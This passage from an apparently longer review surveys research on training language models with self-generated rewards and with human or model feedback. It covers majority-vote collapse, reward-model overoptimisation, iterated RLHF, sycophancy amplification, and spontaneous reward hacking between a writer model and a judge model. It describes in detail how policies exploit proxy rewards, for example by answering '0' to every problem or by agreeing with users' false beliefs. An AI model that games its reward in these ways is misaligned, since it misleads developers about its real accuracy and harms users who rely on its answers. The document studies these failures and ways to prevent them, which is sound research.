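The self-reward follows the same path to one whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If the answer is wrong, accuracy on the question falls to zero as the reward rises.

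Real training takes only a small step towards each of these targets. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share still goes to 1, provided the same answer stays in the lead and its share keeps growing. A fixed reference policy would stop the process at 64% in this example. But Shafayat and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.001, which is so small that the best policy would still give the majority answer almost every time.

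If training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others, its accuracy would rise to that of its original majority vote and stop there. A model that answered correctly half the time, and whose majority vote was right on 65% of questions, would end at 65% accuracy with a self-reward of 100%.

Taking more samples doesn't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from the random error of a small vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. A vote of 11 samples is right about 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2%. The vote is right only when random error makes the less likely answer win, and this happens less often as the vote grows.

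When two answers start with similar probabilities, chance can decide which one wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a question whose two leading answers started close together, and the one that started second won 30% of the time. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, an answer reached 95% probability on 1,792 questions, and no other answer overtook it on any of them.

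### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues compared majority-vote training with training on true answers, using three sets of maths problems for training and separate competition problems for testing. On two of the training sets, majority voting roughly matched the best accuracy from true answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO with about 17,000 problems, accuracy with majority voting rose just as fast at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

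As accuracy collapsed, the self-reward and the KL divergence between the model and its original version both jumped suddenly. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. This earns full reward because identical answers always match the majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem. Such a model is an optimal solution to the training objective its developers set, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent the collapse.

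He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on true answers in three maths competitions, but accuracy later fell while the self-reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per question across all five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. They then combined the settings that had made training most stable, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data.

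The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. The probability reward made solutions too short, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token solution scores 0.35 and a hundred-token one scores 0.00003. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, so they don't penalize length itself, but they do favor repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model predicts its continuation with probability close to 1, so more copies improve the average. In both cases the model became more confident by changing how it wrote, which a developer could notice by reading the output.

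*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in programming. It tested four rewards based on the model's certainty. These rewards helped early in training but later risked reinforcing incorrect programs.

To see what happens to individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model on one maths problem at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 of 25 runs, the model became more confident without any change in whether its most likely answer was correct. Of the other three runs, two turned a wrong answer into a right one and one turned a right answer into a wrong one. This fits the derivation, but if training mostly strengthens the answers a model already prefers, it is hard to see how wrong votes could do anything except harm.

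### How wrong votes can still give useful updates

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. The algorithm adds up the changes from every question in a batch and applies the total to shared parameters. At the batch sizes they studied, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect even on its own question, unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

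If 100 questions each move the model one unit in the same direction, the total movement is 100 units. If the directions are unrelated, the total is only about 10 units, because most of the movement cancels. Wilson and colleagues found that the updates from true labels share a direction, whereas the errors from wrong majority votes were about as unrelated to one another as the updates from random rewards, so the useful part of the total update grows faster than the error as the batch grows.

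They tested this by comparing the direction of each update with that of an update from true labels. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. These are results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, corrected for sampling noise, which is why an estimate can slightly exceed 1:

| Source of the reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
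| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels with errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

For the last two rows, the researchers marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The same number of errors did far more damage when they followed a common rule. A developer therefore needs to know how errors are related as well as how many there are, and can't learn either from the self-reward.

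Training Qwen3-4B-Base with majority voting corrected some of the model's wrong majority answers. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling the unchanged model would produce by chance. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement came from training on other questions. He et al. found something similar when they trained on six problems, one at a time, whose best-rewarded solution was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right.

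True labels still worked better than majority votes. On 500 test problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 24 percentage points, close to the 26 points from true labels. But it raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers by only 3 points, compared with 10 from true labels. Most of the benefit of majority-vote training came from making single answers almost as accurate as the vote already was.

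The self-reward also became less accurate during those 20 steps, even while training was working. It started 0.09 above the model's true accuracy on the training questions, and the gap grew to 0.15. In the run with true labels, where the researchers calculated the same score without training on it, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10.

This experiment was short, used one model, and ended long before the point at which Shafayat and colleagues observed collapses. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive steps were slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards, so they added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their results explain the early gains well, but don't show that errors will keep cancelling over hundreds of steps.

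### Why the number of questions matters

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of the DAPO problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise its preferred answers to a few questions through small, local changes, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

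One experiment trained the model on 32 problems chosen because almost all of its majority votes on them were wrong. After 100 steps, the self-reward was still rising even though every label was wrong, so it was a misleading measure of accuracy on those problems. The model still improved on two separate sets of competition problems.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the effect of dataset size. In its simplest model, each question has two possible answers and its own parameter, and all questions share another parameter that pushes them towards the same answer. Doubling the number of questions halves how often training updates each question's own parameter, but the shared parameter still changes at every step. The model therefore takes longer to settle on separate answers to the questions, which gives a small shared bias more time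 to grow.

With three samples per question, a shared push grows while the favourite answers have less than about 79% of the probability, and fades above that. The number of questions at which collapse becomes likely is roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{s^2g},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each question. The quantity $g$ depends on the model's initial confidence and falls to zero at the 79% threshold. Ding estimated the constant 2.6 from simulations. If the favourite answers start at 62%, $g$ is about 0.51, so $s=0.1$ gives a limit of about 500 questions. Simulations with those settings put it at 536. Below the limit, accuracy stayed near its starting level. Above it, every question ended with the same answer, so the self-reward reached one and accuracy fell to chance.

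Ding also trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. The ordinary network often collapsed, and more often when it had more training questions. Ding then changed the network so that swapping the two groups always reversed its answer, which meant it could not favour one answer on every input. That version never collapsed until Ding added a shared bias back. This is good evidence that the collapse depends on the network being able to favour one answer on every input. The formula was less reliable as a safety check. It predicted that one confident network was stable, but 17 of that network's 42 runs collapsed.

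*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the combination of majority voting and shared parameters, based on a theoretical analysis. It proposes preventing training from directly changing the probabilities of the answer tokens, so that the reward acts only on the reasoning before them.

These results help explain why self-reward often works in test-time training, where a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. These question sets are usually small. He et al. trained on 40 competition problems, and both self-reward and true accuracy rose and then levelled off. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse on a set of 30. They suggest that the model quickly settles on an answer to each question. Once its solutions agree, they all earn the same reward, and training has nothing left to reinforce.

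But test-time training isn't always safe. Wang and colleagues applied majority-vote training to the 1,351 maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.5% | run collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The three models that started with the lowest accuracy got worse, and the other two improved. Training could also fail on small problem sets. On the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, majority-vote training collapsed for the two models that had started below 1% accuracy, while the other three improved.

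Wang and colleagues then changed the method to make each model learn more cautiously from close votes and to discourage it from abandoning answers on which all its samples had once agreed. With these changes, all five models improved on the MMLU-Pro questions, including the weakest, which rose from 39.5% to 45.3%. Better training methods can therefore prevent some failures without labels, but the two runs that had collapsed on the 30 competition problems still collapsed.

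### Methods that prevent collapse

One way to prevent collapse is to keep the labels fixed as the model changes. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question, then trained on those labels. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to that of the usual method. Freezing the source of the training signal had also removed most of the harm in the experiments on test-time training and self-distillation. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, gave updates that contained much less of the true-label direction.

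Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and roughly matched that from training on the full set with true answers. This worked even when they chose the problems by how strongly the original model's answers agreed with each other, which requires no labels.

Another approach is exploration, which means adding a term to the training that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong it has to be for a single question. In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample gives the same answer, and exploration of strength $c$ pulls all $n$ possible answers towards equal probability. There are three regimes:

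- If $c$ is below $1/n$, one answer always comes to dominate.
- If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, the model always ends up giving every answer the same probability.
- In between, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. At a strength of 0.2, and with the other answers equally likely, a leading answer takes over if it starts above about 24% and otherwise fades. Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration early in training, before any answer has a large lead.

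For real majority-vote training, Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers, equal to $c$ times minus the log of the answer's share of the samples. Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each of the seven earns $1+c\ln(8/7)$, and the eighth earns $c\ln 8$. The eighth earns more when $c\ln 7>1$, so the bonus should prevent collapse when $c$ is above 0.51. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6. When they added the bonus after the algorithm had rescaled the rewards, it had to be two to four times as strong.

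They tested the method on 128 maths problems, choosing them so that the model's initial favourite answer was wrong on half. Without the bonus, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of the eligible problems by the end of training. With a bonus of 0.6, it did so on at most 2%. The effect on accuracy was mixed:

| | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
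|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is correct | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers is correct | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate scoring model picks a correct answer from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but removed nearly all the gain in single-answer accuracy. A developer with a good way to choose among answers might prefer the version with the bonus, but the untrained model did best with the scoring model used here.

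Exploration of this kind can't correct a wrong majority on its own. Hwang and Hwang prove that if the reward and the exploration term treat all answers alike, the answers to any one question keep their order of probability. Exploration can stop the leading answer from taking all the probability, but another answer can overtake it only through some other influence, such as training on other questions or an external check.

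A model can also lose accuracy while its answers stay varied. Ding added a bonus that kept the two possible answers balanced across each batch. The bonus stopped the small network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network divided its answers according to a pattern unrelated to the task. High self-reward and balanced answers would both have looked like signs of successful training.

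### When a rising self-reward is informative

A rising self-reward means the model's answers are becoming more consistent, or that it is becoming more confident in them. This is evidence of rising accuracy if the answers the model favoured at the start were mostly correct. Training on self-reward initially matched training on true labels, which suggests that the favoured answers often are mostly correct for maths problems that are not too hard for the model.

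Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, measured the relationship directly on DAPO problems. When most of 64 samples agreed, the majority answer was usually correct, but its accuracy fell sharply when the largest group was small. They used this to design a gentler reward. It gives some credit to every answer according to its frequency, penalises all the solutions when agreement is very low, and gives less weight to questions on which the original model was unsure. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on six maths and science tests:

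| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| Majority vote | 42.2% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 51.0% |
| True labels | 51.4% |

A second model closed less of the gap, reaching 35.8% compared with 39.6% when trained with true labels. Zhang and colleagues also came close to the results of training with true labels, by rewarding solutions whose intermediate steps consistently pointed to their final answer. On one maths test, a small Llama model scored 51.2% with their method and 51.8% with true labels. So a model's own confidence can contain enough information to replace most training labels. But Yu and colleagues needed true answers to show that agreement tracked correctness on those problems, and the relationship may differ for another model or subject.

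He et al. propose a test for whether a model's confidence is a good guide. They train the model on its own majority votes and count the steps until its reward accuracy, the rate at which the self-reward matches the true reward, falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point generally gained more from later training on true answers. Measuring reward accuracy requires the true answers, although He et al. describe the test as needing no ground-truth labels. A developer without labels would see only the self-reward, which keeps rising as the model collapses.

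## Experiments on training from human feedback

Unlike self-reward, RLHF brings in outside information, because people choose between the answers. The proxy reward can still rise while the answers get worse, but measuring this directly would require people to judge many thousands of answers at every stage of training.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgments by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The team trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices, and then trained policies to earn high proxy scores. They also scored the policies' answers with the gold model, treating those scores as the true quality of the answers and keeping them out of training.

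They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting version by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. After reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where the starting policy scores zero, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The gold reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and is back to zero at $e$ times that distance. The proxy reward was harder to fit, but it eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$. Here is an illustrative curve with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, and a proxy reward that rises by 0.35 for each unit of $d$:

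| KL from the start | $d$ | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 2.59 | 0.74 |
| 144 | 12 | 4.20 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 20 | 7.00 | 0.01 |

The proxy curve looks the same before and after the gold reward peaks. The policies at KL 16 and KL 144 earn about the same gold reward, although the second earns three times the proxy reward.

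Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are Gaussian with the same variance. Answers with high proxy scores then tend to have positive noise, and on average the gold reward rises by only half as much as the proxy reward. But it would still rise, so noise of this kind can't explain why it falls. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because the policy moves towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but the policy can write answers so long that the pattern no longer holds.

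Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, which puts the peak later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance, and its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

They also tested a simpler way of using a reward model, in which they drew many answers from the starting policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which is correct. With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it was one about a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes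 too, and an experiment that treats its scores as the truth can't detect them. Human raters' mistakes would go unnoticed in the same way.

Bai and colleagues had already run a check using real human choices. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. The two reward models gave the policies similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policies scored them higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust.

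This check needs no gold model. It works because the two reward models learned from different comparisons and so make different accidental errors. A policy that exploits one model's errors therefore gains less reward from the other. But the same crowdworkers supplied both sets of comparisons. If they favour replies with broken web links, both models will learn to reward such links, and the two scores will rise together.

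### Fresh feedback over several rounds

If a reward model fails because the policy has moved away from its training data, the obvious remedy is to collect new choices on the policy's current answers and retrain. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts for this. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the final gold reward is

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

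A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, but a fourth adds only $0.29\,\beta d$. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so each new reward model has to be as reliable around the current policy as the first one was around the original.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* followed a policy through four rounds of training. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, the gold model judged answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation.

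The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far and restarting the policy from its original version. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well but still better than a single round. With the small proxies, averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one.

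Restarting the policy was especially important. When the team let each round continue from the previous policy, it overoptimised in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The team attributes this to a loss of entropy, since a policy that has nearly stopped varying its answers gives reinforcement learning little to select from. When the policy was restarted each round, with comparisons sampled the same way, it kept improving. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy improved results on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

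Average scores also did not show the whole problem. The team compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards and found that the mismatch grew again at large distances in every round, fastest in the first.

### How a policy can keep its reward model wrong

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that repeated feedback can fail even when every label is accurate, because the policy influences what the next reward model can learn.

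Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the parameters of the reward model that best fits ratings of that policy's answers. A change in $\theta$ affects the training objective $J$ directly, by changing the answers, and indirectly, by changing the reward model that will score them:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

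Ordinary RLHF uses only the first term, because it treats the reward model as fixed while the policy trains. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term parameter steering. They prove that including it is the same as adding a correction to the reward for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle g,\,I(x,y)\rangle .$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters would shift if this answer had slightly more weight in the reward model's training data, and $g$ is the direction in which a shift raises the policy's average reward. The correction is therefore positive if retraining on the answer would raise the policy's scores and negative if it would lower them. An overrated answer will often be penalized, because retraining on an accurate rating of it would lower the policy's scores.

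Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy trained on the full correction would avoid exploiting the reward model's errors. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Retraining on an overrated answer could lower its own score but raise the scores of many others, in which case the correction would be a bonus. Their experiments use a simpler correction that avoids this problem by considering only how retraining on an answer would change that answer's own score. If $U$ is the true rating and the reward model trains on squared error, it is

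$$-(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2,$$

which is a penalty for every overrated answer and a bonus for every underrated one.

In the toy case, an answer is a list of 50 numbers, of which only the first three are meant to matter. The true rating is highest when those three are 2 and the rest are 0. The reward model can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, so it can't represent a rating that peaks and then falls. Under ordinary training, the policy earned high proxy rewards by increasingly using the 47 irrelevant numbers, and its true rating dropped. With the correction, the policy settled close to the ideal answer.

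A simple example shows why the accurate ratings didn't help. Suppose an answer has a useful feature and a useless one, and the reward model starts with weights in the ratio 3 to 1. A policy that maximises this reward, minus a penalty on the size of its answer, will use the two features in the same ratio. People rate that answer accurately, and retraining scales both weights by the same factor, up if the rating is higher than predicted and down if it is lower. The ratio stays at 3 to 1 because the reward model is never trained on an answer with a different one.

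Gauthier and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a loop of this kind overshoots the best answer available at that ratio and settles there. Suppose the ideal answer has 3 units of the useful feature and none of the useless one, the true rating is $10e^{-0.3D^2}$ at distance $D$ from the ideal, and the penalty is 0.1 times the answer's squared length. The policy settles on about 4.1 units of the useful feature and 1.4 of the useless one, for a true rating of 3.8 out of 10. The reward model predicts exactly this rating, so its error on its training data is zero. Further retraining would change neither model, so this is another bad outcome that is performatively stable.

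The researchers then tried the correction on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the original model supplied the preferences for training the reward model. Afterwards, another language model compared the trained versions on 817 questions that test truthfulness:

| Comparison | Corrected version wins | Ordinary version wins | Ties |
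|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction estimated without them | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first version had an unfair advantage because it used the true preferences to choose among answers as well as to train the reward model. The second version estimated the reward model's error from how its scores had changed in the latest update. If an answer's score had just fallen relative to another's, the earlier score was probably too high. These estimates had the correct sign about 93% of the time, but the policy improved only slightly.

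It is also unclear what the test shows about human feedback. The frozen model preferred whichever answer it found more predictable, so the correction may have improved truthfulness partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The results compare trained versions with one another, so they don't show that ordinary training made the model less truthful than it was before training.

### Why the results on fresh feedback differ

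Gauthier and colleagues' tests with small neural networks largely explain why their findings differ from those of the four-round experiments. With a reward model of two 32-unit layers, the policy ended far from the best answer, but this problem largely disappeared with 256 units per layer. A larger network can represent a rating that rises and then falls, so accurate feedback can correct its mistakes.

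Keeping all the old data made a similar difference. Training the small network on the last 500 answers instead of only the latest one didn't reliably help, but training it on every answer since the beginning let the policy approach the best one. Pooling comparisons from all rounds also gave the best results in the four-round experiments. Early answers are useful because they differ from current ones. In the two-feature example, answers with other ratios of the features could let the reward model learn about each feature separately.

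The policies in the two studies also had different chances to recover. Those in the four-round experiments did best when they restarted from the original version, with a reward model that had already learned from the previous rounds' mistakes. Gauthier and colleagues' policies never restarted. Their language-model test combined several of the unfavourable conditions: only the last layer of the reward model could learn, the reward model trained on each new comparison as it arrived, and the policy continued from its current state.

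Fresh feedback therefore seems to work when the reward model can represent what people prefer, its data cover a wide range of answers, and the policy can recover from early mistakes. But both studies used labels from a fixed model or formula. Human raters' preferences may change or contain errors, and pooling would not remove these problems.

### Oscillation and the loss of minority answers

Even with perfect knowledge of people's preferences, the way developers choose which answers to compare can make repeated training unstable. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. For a single prompt, each round updates the probability of an answer $y$ as follows:

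$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)^{m}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-m}\,e^{w_t(y)/\kappa}.$$

Here $w_t(y)$ is the chance that people prefer $y$ to an answer drawn from the comparison pool. The current model writes a share $\lambda$ of that pool, and the rest comes from a fixed source. Many developers update the reference for the KL penalty during training instead of keeping it fixed. The exponent $m$ describes this choice, with $m=0$ for a fixed reference and $m=1$ for one that is always the latest model.

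Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time, that the policy starts by giving each equally often, and that $\kappa$ is 0.1. With a fixed reference, the policy gives A 62% of the time in every later round. If the reference is always the latest model, the same preference counts again in each round, and after ten rounds the policy gives A 99.3% of the time. With $m=0.9$ it also reaches 99.3%, but more slowly. By then the policy almost never gives B, which people prefer 45% of the time, yet the policy's win rate against the original even mixture has risen only from 50% to 52.5%.

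Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If people's preferences follow a strict and consistent ranking, the policy gets arbitrarily close to always giving the top answer as $\lambda/(\kappa(1-m))$ grows. A more varied reference or outside source can't fully prevent this concentration, which is harmful when people want different things, though not when a question has one right answer.

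Preferences can also form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose that each of three answers beats the next with probability $0.5+a$, and that both the reference and the outside source give them equal weight. The policy can't settle on an even mixture if

$$m^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\kappa^2}>1,$$

and goes round the cycle instead. For $a=0.3$ and a pool written entirely by the current model, this happens when $\kappa$ is below 0.17 with a fixed reference, but already below 0.40 with $m=0.9$. A stronger KL penalty, a more stable reference and more comparisons from an outside source all make the loop more stable.

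The team tested these predictions on preferences derived from human ratings of language-model replies. They compared each pair of replies on a randomly chosen attribute, so the preferred reply might be the clearer one in one pair and the more accurate one in another. This produced 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. As predicted, higher values of $m$ and $\lambda/\kappa$ led to more oscillation in the cyclic cases and less variety in the consistent ones. But the experiment simulated the equations for four possible answers to each prompt and didn't train a language model. Cycles were rare even with randomly chosen attributes, which suggests that loss of variety is the more common danger.

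### How training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it to a correlation in the preference data. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with it and 0 if not. When a policy fully optimises the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty, its rate of agreement changes by

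$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\;e^{r/\kappa}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\kappa}\right]},$$

calculated over the replies of the starting policy. Sycophancy on that prompt increases exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing replies have a higher average value of $e^{r/\kappa}$ than the others.

If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction and $\kappa$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$. A policy that agrees with the false belief 30% of the time would do so 54% of the time after training. If developers then use the new policy as the reference for another round, and raters have the same bias, the rate would rise to 76%. A third round under the same conditions would raise it to 90%.

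The effect can also reverse as training gets stronger, because the exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose that corrections always score 1, while agreeing replies score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The reward model then favours corrections on average, by 1 to 0.3. Starting from 30% agreement, the results are:

| Training | Average reward | Agreement with the false belief |
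|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 30% |
| Weak ($\kappa=2$) | 1.00 | 26% |
| Medium ($\kappa=1$) | 1.34 | 31% |
| Strong ($\kappa=0.5$) | 2.36 | 71% |

A developer who tested for sycophancy after weak training would conclude that training reduces it. Stronger training increases sycophancy, but the average reward rises throughout, so the developer couldn't detect this change from the reward.

Shapira and colleagues then ask when the reward model will favour agreement. If it can represent raters' preferences exactly, it will favour agreement on average only if the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction is positive. This average can be negative even when raters usually prefer the agreeing reply in most pairs. For example, if they prefer it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the reward model will favour corrections on average.

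Raters might favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they hold the false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, as in many chatbot feedback systems.

The researchers tested how often public reward models give higher rewards to replies that agree with the user than to replies that correct the user. They took factual questions, added either a wrong suggestion from the user or an unjustified challenge by the user to an earlier answer, and generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each prompt. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several replies from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on the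 prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and decreased on the rest.

This test supports the theory, but the bias isn't universal, since the reward models gave higher rewards to corrections on most prompts. Developers who track only the average over all prompts could easily miss the harm on the minority of prompts where the bias appears.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with false beliefs. For the strong training in the table, a penalty of 0.86 points would hold agreement at its original 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that don't increase sycophancy, the right penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the normally trained policy. But developers need to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Collecting more choices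 from the same raters wouldn't solve the problem, because the reward model would be learning their preferences correctly.

### Language models as judges

Developers can replace human raters with a language model, which is cheaper and may avoid some human biases. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested using the same model as both writer and judge. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored 23 college application essays and wrote feedback on them, and another copy revised each essay in response. The two copies repeated this five times. Three people with a background in the humanities then rated each version, using the same scoring guide as the judge.

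The judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, and the human ratings fell in the last round. Both kept improving only on grammar and punctuation. The model's parameters never changed, so the writer and judge drifted away from human judgement only because they were responding to each other's text.

When the researchers gave the essays to a copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't taken part in the exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and people's also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the previous exchange. Their shared history therefore seems to have led both copies to make the same mistakes. GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but people rated its later essays higher than its earlier ones. Both models are much weaker than those of 2026, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models.

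Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, got better results from a loop that did change the model's parameters. They first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written examples of following instructions, and on examples of judging answers that they had filtered to match human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them itself. The researchers paired its highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the next version to prefer the first. They did this twice:

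| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Grade-school maths | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

Human judgements agreed with the rising win rates. Three people compared each model's answers to 50 instructions with those of a baseline model, without knowing which was which. Later versions had a larger advantage over the baseline. The model also became a slightly better judge without any new human examples of judging (second row), which is encouraging too.

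The human test was small, though, and the researchers judged it themselves. Answers also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so part of the improvement may be a preference for length that people and GPT-4 share. The last two rows use questions with known answers, and accuracy on them fell by about three percentage points between the first and third models, even as the model won more comparisons. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such tests as roughly unchanged, and scores on a broad knowledge test did stay level.

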